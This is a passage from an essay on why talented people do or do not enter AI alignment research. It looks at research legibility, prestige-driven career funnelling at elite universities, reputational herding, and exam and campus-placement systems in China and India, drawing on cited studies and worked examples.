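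A committee that reads three pieces of work closely could help the researcher with the forum post, because one deep result counts for more there than in a long list of publications. But somebody on the committee has to be able to understand the result, and experienced alignment researchers are scarce. *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* asks what a paper is worth if a model can produce it from one simple prompt, and *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* predicts that plausible papers will multiply faster than anyone can check them.

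If employers can't find enough readers, Holmstrom's formula suggests they will rely more on what they believed before seeing a researcher's work. Suppose AI makes conference papers as hard to interpret as forum posts. Each would then raise the researcher's pay by $2,000, and employers would base 90 per cent of their estimate on their earlier beliefs. For someone at the start of a career, those beliefs are likely to rest on the name of a university or a recommendation from a well-known person. The researcher who chose the theory problem would lose less by her choice, but a researcher from an unknown university would find it harder to show her ability with either kind of work.

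### Is illegibility the price of new work?

A new field can't have settled standards, and some alignment researchers would say that work on questions nobody has answered before is bound to be hard to judge. Making it easier to judge could even do harm. If funders rewarded only what outsiders can score, people would move to problems with public tests, the kind on which Chen and colleagues' AI agents already did better than experienced researchers. A field might also welcome people who are willing to work without outside recognition, because they probably care about the problem, though some may be willing only because they have savings.

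This argument is convincing for research like the theory problem. Even experienced safety researchers disagreed about which proposals were good, and clearer application forms wouldn't have changed that. But it doesn't explain most of what the interview study found. An organisation can use job titles that outsiders recognise, make sure the final interviewer has read the application, and tell rejected applicants why they were rejected without changing what anyone researches.

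When the research itself makes ability or achievement hard to judge, recognition may only be delayed, as it was for the work on grokking. A researcher with a permanent post can wait two years for others to see the value of a result, but one on a six-month grant needs something the funder can judge before the money runs out. She may therefore choose to write a conference paper even if she thinks a theory problem matters more.

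## Prestige and the jobs that talented people come to want

A researcher who writes a conference paper because funders can judge it has already chosen to work on alignment. Many students who could do alignment research never consider it, perhaps partly because they learn at university to want other jobs.

### How students learn which jobs rank highest

In *Career Funneling* (2016), Binder, Davis and Bloom tried to explain why so many graduates of elite American universities go into so few occupations. In 2007, 47 per cent of Harvard's final-year students took jobs in finance or consulting. In 2013 and 2014 the researchers interviewed 27 people from Harvard and 29 from Stanford, for one to two hours each. Thirty-nine were still students and 17 had graduated within the previous three years. The researchers asked the interviewees what they had planned to do when they arrived at university, what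 had changed, and which jobs they considered high or low in status.

Most had arrived with high ambitions and little idea of what jobs existed. Only two knew anything about finance, both because a parent worked on Wall Street, and none knew anything about consulting. One, who later became an officer of one of Harvard's main investment clubs, had thought a career in finance meant being a bank teller or an accountant.

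Much of what students learned about careers came from recruiters. At Stanford, the consultancy Bain held an information session on the first day of classes. Applications to the three leading consultancies were due about two weeks later, and applicants learned within another week whether they had an interview. The careers centre charged firms for gold, silver or platinum access to students, and technology companies paid the computer science department's recruiting forum. A Harvard student said his careers office had one section for consulting, one for finance, one for all non-profits and one for everything else.

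The contest then made the jobs attractive to people used to winning contests. A graduate whom Binder and colleagues call Nathan had been heading for public service, but he joined what he called a stampede of applicants because he was afraid of missing out, and he had a banking internship by his second year. Others treated an offer as proof of how they ranked among their friends. The jobs also looked safe, because a bank would train someone who had studied English, and many students believed they could leave after two or three years for the work they really wanted.

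Students went on to judge every other job by this standard. One Harvard student supposed that firms that didn't recruit there were mediocre, and was sceptical of any that recruited at a state university. A Stanford graduate who cared deeply about education dropped her plan to train as a teacher because teaching seemed beneath her degree, and decided to get a master's and work for a foundation or manage a group of schools instead. Students who think this way will think very little of an alignment nonprofit with a dozen staff and no stall at the careers fair, whatever work it does.

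Debt can't explain much of this, because both universities gave generous financial aid and their graduates owed little. Pay might explain more, but Binder and colleagues had no comparison group of similar students whom recruiters never visited, so they can't say how many would have gone into banking for the money anyway. They also found their first interviewees through finance, consulting and law clubs, and only later looked for people with other plans. But The Real World of College (2014), a separate study of 40 Harvard students from a range of subjects, most commonly English, history and social studies, found the same narrowing from varied interests to a few well-paid jobs.

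The jobs that talented graduates most want have changed over time. In the 1950s and 1960s, the State Department and the CIA attracted many of the most sought-after graduates. Medicine, law and corporate business stood out later, and by 2014 law had become less attractive relative to technology. An occupation can therefore become desirable within a generation, though those that did so recently had large recruiting budgets.

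### Where graduates go now

*The Graduating Class of 2026* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) reports that, among Harvard graduates going straight into work, nearly a fifth chose finance, 17 per cent consulting and 15 per cent technology. Since 62 per cent of respondents were going straight into work, these fields took about a third of the whole class. A year earlier, The Harvard Crimson reported 21 per cent for finance, 18 for technology and 14 for consulting. *The Graduating Class of 2024* (Yan and Girma, 2024) reports that the three fields' combined share rose from 41 per cent in 2023 to more than half in 2024.

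More than half of graduates entering finance and consulting in 2026 named salary or prestige as their main motive, compared with 13 per cent of other graduates. The figure doesn't separate salary from prestige, and these jobs usually offer both. Among graduates from families with incomes under $40,000, more than 40 per cent of those starting work chose technology, where starting pay was highest, so money may well have mattered more to them than prestige.

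Many graduates who go into finance or consulting don't expect to stay. In Harvard's 2014 survey, 31 per cent were entering those fields, but only about 6 per cent wanted to be in them ten years later. In 2026, more than 15 per cent hoped to be in academia by their ten-year reunion. Alignment organisations could try to recruit such people at 30, but by then the recruits would face the difficulties that experienced professionals described in the interview study on entering AI safety.

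Some Princeton students apply to banks as a precaution, because recruiting can begin in the first year and a student who waits may lose the chance. Kazemipour (2026), in *Facing a Job Market Shaped by AI, Seniors Reevaluate Their Paths*, spoke to 15 students, four of whom had applied for finance jobs with little interest in the work. AI is now making these jobs less safe. Students reported that banks were taking on fewer junior analysts, and one had sent about 40 applications to finance and venture capital firms out of panic. At Harvard, about a fifth of all graduates and 36 per cent of those entering technology had changed their plans because of AI. A less secure job market could make alignment look less risky by comparison, or make students compete harder for the conventional jobs that remain.

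### Failing in company

A graduate who is unimpressed by prestige may still have good reason to follow the crowd. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who want the labour market to think well of their judgement may copy each other's investments and ignore good information of their own. Society loses that information, but someone who fails along with everyone else can share the blame.

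Suppose that two graduates, Clara and Dan, each choose between a consulting firm and an alignment nonprofit. The two jobs are equally likely to be the better choice, and everyone will find out which was better some years later. Half of all graduates are good judges, whose first impression is right 80 per cent of the time. The rest are right only half the time, and nobody knows which kind any graduate is. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through the model step by step. The model also assumes that good judges notice the same facts, so two good judges always get the same impression, even when it is wrong.

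Clara chooses first and joins the consulting firm. Dan's own impression favours the nonprofit. His impression and hers are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and he thinks each job is equally likely to be right. The table shows the probability that later employers would give to Dan being a good judge if they assumed he had followed his own impression.

| | Dan joins the consulting firm | Dan joins the nonprofit |
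|---|---|---|
| His choice proves right | 65% | 53% |
| His choice proves wrong | 46% | 13% |
| Average | 56% | 33% |

To get the 13 per cent, employers reason that Clara and Dan disagreed and so can't both be good judges. The probability that only Dan is good, that he was wrong and that Clara's coin toss came up right is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025. The probability that only Clara is good and the same choices followed is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, and for two poor judges it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Dan's reputation is then

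0.025 / (0.025 + 0.1 + 0.0625) ≈ 13 per cent.

In this example, Dan does slightly better by succeeding alone (53 per cent) than by failing with Clara (46 per cent), so Keynes's remark that it is better for a reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally doesn't quite hold. Failing alone, however, would hurt Dan badly.

Employers will eventually realise that people in Dan's position always copy, and will learn nothing from his joining the consulting firm. His reputation there will be 50 per cent, well above the 33 per cent he can expect at the nonprofit. If employers pay $200,000 for a good judge, $100,000 for a poor one and the expected value for anyone in between, joining the nonprofit costs him, on average, about $17,000 a year in later pay. He will still join it if the work is worth more than that to him.

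Scharfstein and Stein thought that people would herd only if good judges tended to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, Dan could expect a reputation of 45 per cent in either job and would have no reason to copy Clara. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this depends on both jobs being thought equally likely to be the better choice at the start. If everyone initially thinks that consulting has a 60 per cent chance of being better, Dan can expect a reputation of 48 per cent if he follows Clara and 42 per cent if he chooses differently, even when mistakes are unrelated. If enough graduates choose in turn, copying is certain to start at some point.

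Real employers know less than the ones in the model. A bank that reads Dan's CV in 2032 may never find out whether the nonprofit achieved anything, and will mostly notice whether it recognises the name. That probably makes the unusual choice worse for him, because employers may give him no credit even if he succeeds there. But consulting is the conventional choice in this example only because Clara went first. In a mathematics department whose best student has just left for MATS, the same reasoning would favour alignment.

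### Rank inside universities

Someone who wants to do alignment research as a professor enters a much more rigid hierarchy. *Quantifying Hierarchy and Dynamics in US Faculty Hiring and Retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined nearly 300,000 professors at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. A fifth of universities had trained 80 per cent of the professors with American doctorates, and five universities had trained about one in eight. Depending on the field, only 5 to 23 per cent of professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. Top universities may attract and train better researchers, but a student choosing a supervisor still has to consider the pattern, because an excellent alignment group at a little-known university may teach her more and yet leave her with a poorer chance of a faculty post.

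Hiring committees also look at publications, and novel work can count against a candidate. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent over about 15 years, but not over the first three. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, meaning journals whose recent articles are cited less often.

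Candidates for a first faculty post have usually been publishing for only a few years, so a committee that counts recent citations and papers in well-known journals will undervalue some of the people whose work later matters most. Reading three chosen papers, as Huiberts recommends, should make this mistake less common.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much researchers feel such pressure. The study surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what stops them from doing research on human subjects, such as experiments on how chatbots affect people. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), concerns about careers averaged 0.93 and concerns about publication 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding.

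Some cases were more severe than these averages suggest. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted better benchmark scores, planned to slip in the questions that mattered while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A woman in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research and decide that she didn't belong as a theorist.

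The low averages are weak evidence about career pressure in alignment as a whole. Bo and colleagues asked about one kind of research, and 71 per cent of their respondents worked in academia. They recruited mainly through a conference for people already in the field, so people who had left because of career worries were unlikely to take part.

### From fringe concern to sought-after place

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A student who repeated such worries to a machine learning professor risked looking foolish. The following year, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned part of the subject into ordinary machine learning questions that a doctoral student could study without mentioning human extinction.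 One such question was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so would let it finish faster.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. OpenAI announced its superalignment team that July, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were running safety fellowships under their own names.

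Fellowships became hard to get into over the same years. MATS went from accepting a third of its applicants to about one in twenty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* compares the most selective programmes to Ivy League universities and calls MATS "quite prestigious". A low acceptance rate can create prestige among people who know nothing about the work, much as students at Harvard and Stanford came to value jobs because their classmates were competing for them. But acceptance rates are an unreliable measure of quality, since a programme can lower its rate just by shortening its application form.

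Safety researchers can now have more prestige than people who once had better academic standing. At the 2026 conference where Bo and colleagues recruited participants, one governance researcher observed that safety groups had "money and presence", and some participants felt AI ethics got less attention. Other scholars criticise AI safety for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and for shutting out people who don't share its ideas. One student suspected that safety researchers look down on universities because they think much of the best work has come from elsewhere.

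Alignment research's new prestige is uneven. A job at Anthropic will impress a recruiter who has never heard of interpretability, but a job at a small theory nonprofit probably won't. Prestige may therefore lead people to change employers within the field as well as to enter it, and it most strongly favours the companies whose models need checking.

### Who ranks highest within the field

In most organisations people compete to become the boss, because the boss gets more pay and status. Żurek argues in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that AI safety reverses this, rewarding researchers more than the people who lead its organisations. Someone who founds a nonprofit takes on more risk and responsibility than a technical researcher, often for no extra reward.

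Students who run university AI safety groups get years of practice in recruiting and organising, but most of them want to be researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better. Would-be founders also have reason to do research first, because funders and start-up programmes look for credibility, which people mostly earn through research. The field therefore selects founders for their research skills, which they will use less and less as founders.

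This ranking may leave the field with less research as well as fewer managers. A good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers, and a research manager can make several people more productive without being an outstanding researcher. Żurek suspects that researchers sometimes take over running an organisation out of duty when it can't find a leader, which would hide the shortage of leaders from outsiders.

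Some people who hire for the field instead consider leadership and strategy its most respected work. They also have a practical reason to prefer researchers as managers. An organisation can teach a researcher to run a team, but it would struggle to teach someone with a business degree enough machine learning to decide which projects matter. This is a good reason to have a researcher set research priorities, but a poor reason to have one handle contracts and salaries.

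Experience gained outside AI safety may also be undervalued. Żurek wrote that almost no groups outside AI safety have experience of building up a field, and told one reader that people with this experience are hard to find because their job titles rarely mention it. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that the environmental movement has been doing this work for more than a century, and that labour and religious movements employ many people with the same skills. A fellowship could help these people move into AI safety. Żurek spent six months learning field-building full-time on the Astra fellowship, which has a track for it.

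### What more prestige would do

Higher standing would help people whether or not they care about status for its own sake. It would help people like Dan, who thinks the nonprofit is the better choice but follows Clara anyway, and it would reassure a student whose parents have never heard of alignment. It would also lower the return penalty if employers outside the field came to recognise the organisation on a CV.

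Prestige would also attract some people who don't care mainly about the problem. Suppose that 100 people apply for 20 places on a fellowship, and 80 of them care mainly about the problem. The fellowship then becomes famous and 1,000 people apply, of whom 400 care mainly about the problem. There are now five times as many committed applicants, but if the organisers can't tell them from the others, they will admit about 8 of them, compared with 16 before. The new fellows may well be more able than the earlier ones, since the organisers had more people to choose from.

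Ambitious people can do excellent research when others are able to judge it, and Holmstrom's model predicts that they will work harder because of this. They are more of a problem where the most recognized work isn't the most useful, because they are more likely to choose a benchmark paper over a theory problem, or to move to a company's product team if it has more prestige. They may also leave when fashions change. So even if high rewards don't deter committed people, how a field gives out recognition matters more when it recruits through prestige.

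Organisations could also make alignment more visible to students without making it more exclusive. The students at Harvard and Stanford heard about consulting because firms came to campus in the first weeks of term, and recruiters may matter even more in India, where universities organise much of the hiring. A small nonprofit could go to the same fairs and give its jobs titles that outsiders would understand. This would reach students who worry about AI but don't know they could be paid to work on it, though it would do little to attract those who only want a famous employer.

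## Education systems built on exams and campus placement

Students at Harvard and Stanford learn which jobs rank highest mostly after they arrive, from recruiters and from each other. In China and India, much of the ranking happens earlier, through exams, and many Indian universities then organise the hiring. A student can spend years working towards goals that everyone around them recognises, and alignment research isn't one of those goals.

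### How one rank steers a career

China's roughly 2,000 universities admit students mainly on their score in the gaokao, an exam taken at the end of the last school year. In India, applicants to the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most sought-after engineering schools, take a joint entrance exam, and their rank determines which institute and subject they can enter. Ravinder Kaur, a sociologist at IIT Delhi quoted in Times Higher Education's *IITs*, says that "every middle-class Indian would like to send one child to an IIT".

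Entrance-exam rank can still matter when students look for work. According to Careers360's *IIT Placement Guidelines*, the institutes told students in June 2026 to leave their ranks off their CVs because a degree reflects years of work rather than a moment's performance in an exam. One student told Careers360 that some large firms want people who ranked in the top 1,000. Another, from IIT Kanpur's placement team, said that only a few quantitative trading firms still ask for ranks.

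Any recruiter in Mumbai knows what an exam rank of 300 means, but few could judge an interpretability project. A student with a high rank therefore has more to lose than one with a low rank by moving to work where nobody asks about rank.

### High scorers start fewer firms

In *Entrepreneurial Reluctance*, Bai, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied whether Chinese graduates with high gaokao scores start companies. For an earlier version (2022), they matched university admission records from 1999 to 2003 with the owners of every firm registered in China by February 2015. The 1.8 million graduates in their sample had started about 170,000 firms, and most of the founders were still in their early thirties or younger.

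The researchers compared graduates of the same university. In those years most applicants chose universities before they knew their scores, and only their first choice really counted, so people with quite different scores ended up in the same classes. Of all graduates, 7.2 per cent had started a firm. Someone who scored one standard deviation (68 points) higher than a fellow student was 0.76 percentage points less likely to have done so, a relative drop of about 10 per cent.

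The figures changed somewhat before publication. *Startups or the State*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, gives a sample of 1.57 million. It reports a drop of about 7 per cent overall, but 11 to 14 per cent within each broad group of subjects. The overall figure may be smaller because it also compares people from different universities.

Lack of money doesn't explain the pattern. High scorers tended to come from better schools and richer counties, and people from those backgrounds were more likely to start firms. The gap between high and low scorers was also wider among students from better schools and from cities.

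Graduates who scored one standard deviation higher founded firms that were about 10 per cent more likely to invest in other firms, slightly less likely to close, and perhaps more likely to reach the stock market. This is evidence against the idea that high scorers are bad at business because they learned little beyond passing exams. High scorers might look more able than they are if they started only the most promising firms. Bai and colleagues tried to correct for this by using differences in how many of a student's classmates came from entrepreneurial provinces, and the results hardly changed.

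They think the most likely explanation is opportunity cost, meaning the value of what a person gives up. As in Roy's model, high scorers could be better founders than their classmates and still choose state jobs, because those jobs reward their ability even more than founding a company would.

The survey evidence fits this explanation. Bai and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 students graduating between 2010 and 2015. Those who scored one standard deviation higher earned 2.6 to 2.9 per cent more in their first job and were more likely to get a job with local residence rights, which give a family access to schools and health care. They were also more likely to join the state sector. SCCEI reports that 64 per cent of the students ranked state-owned companies as their first choice of employer.

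High scorers were especially reluctant to start firms in provinces where state jobs paid far more than private ones. If this pay advantage doubled, the gap in firm creation between high and low scorers grew by about a fifth. Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Reluctant Entrepreneurs* that when China shrank its state-owned companies, some of their highly skilled employees started businesses. These employees could evidently have done so earlier but had better options.

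Bai and colleagues don't claim to have proved what causes the pattern, and they expect other countries to differ. In the United States, Levine and Rubinstein found that people with high scores on a military aptitude test were more likely to own incorporated businesses. The difference would make sense if state jobs keep Chinese high scorers from starting businesses, since such jobs are less attractive to Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their exams.

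A job at Anthropic, unlike a fellowship, is a job at a company, and it may look as good as one at a state bank. But for a student in Beijing who can't easily get hired at Anthropic, a higher exam score mostly leads to a better safe job, which the student would put at risk by attempting alignment research.

### Waiting for a government post

Many Indian graduates also want to work for the state, and some spend years studying full time for the recruitment exams. *The Long-Run Costs of Highly Competitive Exams for Government Jobs* (Mangal, 2022) examines what applicants did when most of the jobs disappeared. The southern state of Tamil Nadu, which was short of money, stopped most recruitment except of doctors, teachers and police from November 2001 to July 2006. Vacancies in the affected services fell by 86 per cent, from about 2,100 a year to about 300.

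The posts that the state still advertised attracted about as many applications as before, even though the success rate in normal years had often been below 1%.

Mangal compared men due to finish their degrees during the freeze with older graduates, then compared that gap with the same gap in other Indian states. The freeze reduced the share of these young graduates in work by about 9 percentage points, from a base of 73 per cent. Around half of this fall came from higher unemployment, and most of the rest came from men taking postgraduate courses, which many candidates use to prepare for exams.

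The lost government jobs can't directly explain this, since there were only about 550 for each year group, or 0.05 per cent of its members. Men with too little schooling to sit the exams worked as much as before. Wages rose by about 8 per cent among people in work, which suggests that fewer people were looking for ordinary jobs, not that employers wanted fewer workers.

Candidates had some good reasons to keep studying. Nobody knew when the freeze would end, and anyone who stopped risked falling behind those who hadn't. Exams also became rarer, so candidates who overestimated their chances may have taken longer to realize it.

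The harm was still visible in surveys from 2014 to 2019, when the men were in their thirties. More of them described themselves as unoccupied than Mangal would have expected without the freeze. Fewer had married or set up their own households, and older relatives were putting off retirement. Their households spent about 12 per cent less per earner, though the margin of error just includes no change.

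These later results are less certain than the earlier ones. Answers to a direct question about employment showed no effect, and incomes varied too much for Mangal to tell whether the men earned less. The men also held far fewer government jobs than the freeze alone could explain, by a factor of about ten. Either the survey included too many of the men the freeze had hurt, or their exam skills had faded while they waited.

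Mangal suggests that states should hold exams regularly and on time. A regular, punctual schedule would also help applicants to alignment fellowships, who may wait half a year to reapply after a rejection from which they learned nothing. Waiting usually harms them much less, though, because an engineer can keep a job while applying, and many exam candidates don't work at all.

### What a government job is worth

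Mangal (2024), in *How Much Are Government Jobs in Developing Countries Worth?*, tried to estimate the monetary value such candidates place on a government job. In early 2020 he surveyed 147 people studying in private libraries in Pune, a city where candidates from across the state of Maharashtra go to prepare. Each year of study costs them a year's pay, so how long they are willing to continue roughly indicates how much they value the job.

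Suppose that a candidate could earn 20,000 rupees a month in private work, and that his parents give him 8,000 a month while he studies. Another year of study then costs him 12,000 for each month of it. If he has a 1-in-200 chance of passing and would hold the job for 30 years, the attempt is worthwhile, ignoring interest and his attitude to risk, only when

0.005 × 30 × (monthly value of the job − 20,000) ≥ 12,000,

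so the job must be worth at least 100,000 rupees a month to him. If he wrongly believes that his chance is 1 in 100, a value of 60,000 is enough to keep him studying.

Mangal used a more detailed model to estimate that the candidates valued a government job at 250,000 rupees a month or more. A tehsildar, a local revenue official, has one of the best-paid jobs these exams lead to and earns the equivalent of about 81,000 a month over a career. At least two thirds of the job's value therefore came from something other than pay. Mangal concluded that neither overestimates of the salary nor enjoyment of studying could explain the gap.

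When Mangal held group discussions with candidates for government jobs in India, they talked mostly about how people in their villages would see their work, and about the status, authority and power that officials have there. These jobs are also secure for life, and some offer opportunities to take bribes, but prestige can matter more than a salary to people who grew up seeing officials at the top of local society.

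The estimates are imprecise, and people who move to Pune to study are more committed than most candidates. About three quarters of the sample would otherwise have gone into farming or business. A computer science graduate with an offer from a bank has a much better alternative and may care less about what people in a village think.

### A hiring season that comes once

IIT students usually look for their first job through campus placement, in which employers recruit them through the institute before they graduate. IIT Madras' *Recruiters Guide & Policies Document Placements 2025-26* set student registration for 7 August and the first interviews for 1 December. Its *Placement Guidelines and Policies* made registration voluntary and valid for one academic year. Students could have only one job offer, had 24 hours to accept or reject it, and left the process once a company had selected them.

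Institutes differ on whether a student can try something else first and return to campus placement later, as IIT Hyderabad's *Placement Rules and Regulations*, IIT Kanpur's *Placement Policy for Students 2024-25* and IIT Guwahati's *Deferred Placement Policy* show.

| Institute and season | Who can use placement after graduating |
|---|---|
| IIT Madras, 2025–26 | Graduates who found no job for "genuine reasons", if the institute approves |
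| IIT Hyderabad, 2025–26 | Founders working with its start-up incubator, and students who deferred for medical leave, preparation for higher studies or similar reasons; once, within two years |
| IIT Kanpur, 2024–25 | Nobody who has already taken part; students can use the service only once |
| IIT Guwahati, 2023–24 | Founders, candidates for national civil or engineering service exams, and applicants whom foreign universities rejected; once, within one or two years |

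None of these rules mentions research fellowships. Hyderabad's wording may allow them, but Guwahati's probably doesn't. A Guwahati graduate could return to campus placement after two years of preparing for the civil service exam, but apparently not after three months of alignment research.

Students can look for jobs outside the placement system, though some rules make this harder. Kanpur bars students registered for placement from applying directly to companies that are recruiting on campus that year or did so in the previous two. If a graduate loses a campus job through no fault of their own, the institute will put them in touch with five employers, but it doesn't do this for anyone who resigns.

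Students may also have to pay if they back out of a job they have accepted. IIT Kanpur asked students who would not be joining their employer to give notice by 15 April, and still charged them the 2 per cent of first-year take-home pay that it charges everyone who finds a job through placement. At IIIT Allahabad, an engineering institute outside the IIT system, the penalty under the 2025–26 rules was two months' pay. In Careers360's *IIIT Allahabad fines B.Techs who accept campus placement offers*, students allege they were told they might not get their degrees if they didn't pay.

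Fellowships follow a different calendar from campus placement. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* describes a residential programme that ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026. The *Opportunities Board* on effectivealtruism.org gives its application deadline as 10 July, which was seven months after placement interviews began at Madras. A final-year student who wanted to take part would have had to turn down a job before applying, or accept one and then ask the employer to wait.

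The stipend probably isn't what stops such a student. The fellowship paid 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, roughly twice the median pay of graduates who found jobs through placement at IIT Bombay in 2024–25, which was 2 million rupees a year according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Bombay average salary hits Rs 26.45 lakh, 1,422 students placed*. Singapore is expensive, but the bigger difference is that the fellowship ends in December, while the campus job continues.

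Placement isn't entirely safe, either. Of the 2,040 students who took part at IIT Bombay that year, 1,422 accepted an offer, so about three in ten didn't. Companies also sometimes withdraw offers. Mishra reports in *IITs bar over 20 companies from placements after last-minute offer withdrawals* that some did so as late as June or July, just before the graduates were due to start. By then, the students had missed other companies' hiring season.

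### Do exam systems make people timid?

Bai and colleagues have some evidence against the common claim that years of exams teach students to avoid risk. In 2011 they asked students whether they would prefer a certain 1,000 yuan or a lottery that paid between nothing and 2,000, and whether securing a certain return on an investment matters more than taking risks for a higher one. Students with high exam scores gave much the same answers as students with low scores at the same university.

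However, all of these students had grown up with the gaokao. If preparing for it made everyone more cautious, comparing high and low scorers wouldn't reveal it. Someone might also risk 1,000 yuan but refuse to risk a career. Bai and colleagues accept that their measures were imperfect. Testing the claim properly would require comparing similar people who grew up with and without such an exam.

The Tamil Nadu candidates are harder to call timid. Although they wanted secure jobs, they gave up years of pay for a small chance of getting one, which is a bigger gamble than most alignment fellows take. Their families and villages understood why they took that career risk.

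Engineering students also change how much risk they take as conditions change, so their caution isn't a fixed trait. *IIT Placements 2025-2026* (Sachdeva, November 2025) reported that more of them were rejecting guaranteed early offers to try for something better in the main hiring round. In earlier years, when the job market looked uncertain, students had preferred the guaranteed jobs.

Even someone with no fear of risk may have good reason to stay on the standard path. Suppose that Meera, a final-year student, can get a campus job at 2 million rupees a year. If she tries alignment research instead, she has a 30 per cent chance of a post at 3 million. Suppose too that she could still get the 2 million job through placement after failing, but only 1.4 million if she had to apply on her own. With a right to return to placement, the attempt is worth an average of

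0.3 × 3 million + 0.7 × 2 million = 2.3 million rupees a year,

and without it

0.3 × 3 million + 0.7 × 1.4 million = 1.88 million.

Meera should try alignment research if she can return to campus placement afterwards, and otherwise take the campus job. An observer who didn't know the placement rules might think she lacked courage if she took the job. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much less IIT graduates earn if they skip placement. If good companies hire freely off campus, the right to return matters little.

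A right to return to campus placement will also not bring in many people who have no strong wish to do something else. IIT Bombay let the class of 2014–15 return for placement interviews within two years if their businesses failed. According to BOOM's *Engineers Entrepreneurs IIT Students Take Startup Plunge*, 12 students skipped placement to start a business, while more than 1,000 got jobs in the first phase of hiring. Without figures from before the policy, it is impossible to tell how many of the 12 would have skipped placement anyway.

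Exams may influence what people want more than how much risk they will take to get it. Mangal suspects that the Pune candidates learned to value government jobs by growing up around officials who had power. A student who has heard since age 14 that success means an IIT and then a famous company might take large risks to join that company and none to join an alignment nonprofit.

### Entry to alignment research

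The direct evidence on alignment is mostly course announcements and personal accounts. No available source includes a count of students in India, China, South Korea or Singapore who considered the field and decided against it, or a survey of their reasons.

India has had introductory programmes for several years. In 2023 AISCF IIT Delhi offered all of the institute's students a free eight-week reading group with a syllabus from BlueDot Impact. The following year Axiom Futures ran an eight-to-ten-week course for students and young professionals, as *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* describes. These courses show some interest, but because students can take them without giving up placement, they don't show how many people would leave the standard path. Neither announcement indicates what participants did next.

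At least a few people from these countries do get into selective programmes. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports on a three-month fellowship in Cape Town that accepted about one applicant in 100. Its ten fellows included people from China, India and Singapore. The fellows from those three countries may have been unusual in having family support, savings or education abroad.

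There is even less evidence about parental pressure. Kalinga TV's *IITians rejects placements for start-ups, civil service exams* quotes Nikhil Pai, an IIT student who skipped placement and whose family was "initially worried", but Pai was interested in business development, not alignment. Some parents who paid for years of exam coaching probably do object to an insecure research career, but parents in California may object too, and nobody has compared the two groups.

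*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a first-hand account, reports that Chinese people described an American's wish to go to college to change the world as "childishly naive and utterly impractical", and calls this a very common view. If the view is that common, recruiters who appeal to altruism will struggle in China, though the same post mentions many bright students and recently laid-off researchers who were eager for work. This is one person's impression, and it concerns how people talk about careers more than what they would do if offered a good job.

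Chinese students may also see less need for the work. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students can believe that and still want to reduce the harm, but those who aren't worried about AI have little reason to give up a good job to make it safer, even if their parents wouldn't object.

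The evidence for South Korea is a passing remark. A visitor who spoke to participants at an AI event there wrote in *Annyeong Haseyo to the AI Prosperity Revolution* that AI careers in the country are "highly structured, competitive, and linear". That may well be true, but the post is about building applications and doesn't discuss alignment researchers.

### Visas, distance and local employers

A graduate from Chennai might turn down a fellowship in Berkeley because she does not want to give up a job she got through campus placement or upset her parents. She might also be unable to get a visa, or see no employer in India who would hire her afterwards. A count of the Indian fellows in an American programme would not distinguish between these reasons.

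Local employers vary a good deal between these countries. Singapore and South Korea both have state AI safety institutes, which jointly tested whether AI agents leak private data (Singapore AISI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A network like this association can make AI safety more respectable without offering many jobs.

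In India, a government programme for "safe and trusted AI" has chosen projects on deepfake detection, gender bias and security testing (AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*). These belong to the wider field of AI safety, and working on them would build useful skills. But a student who wants to study whether advanced models deceive their users will probably have to look abroad or work remotely. If she goes to the United States on a J-1 visa, she will have little time to find a job afterwards.

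Unfamiliar customs may put some people off before they even apply for a visa. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Khvostov points out that much AI safety material is written for readers who already know British and American career norms and a particular style of public argument. He suggests local routes into the field for skilled mid-career people. Someone who doesn't know that a public blog post can count in an application would need more than a translated course.

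Fellowships could distinguish some of these causes using records they probably already have. SPAR is online and part-time, so an Indian student can join without getting a visa, leaving a degree or missing placement interviews, while MATS requires fellows to move. If Indian students make up a much larger share of qualified applicants to SPAR than to MATS, the likely obstacles are visas, distance and having to leave the standard path. If they make up a small share of both, the cause is probably what they hear about the field or what they have learned to want before they consider applying.

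## Which people insecurity and screening leave out

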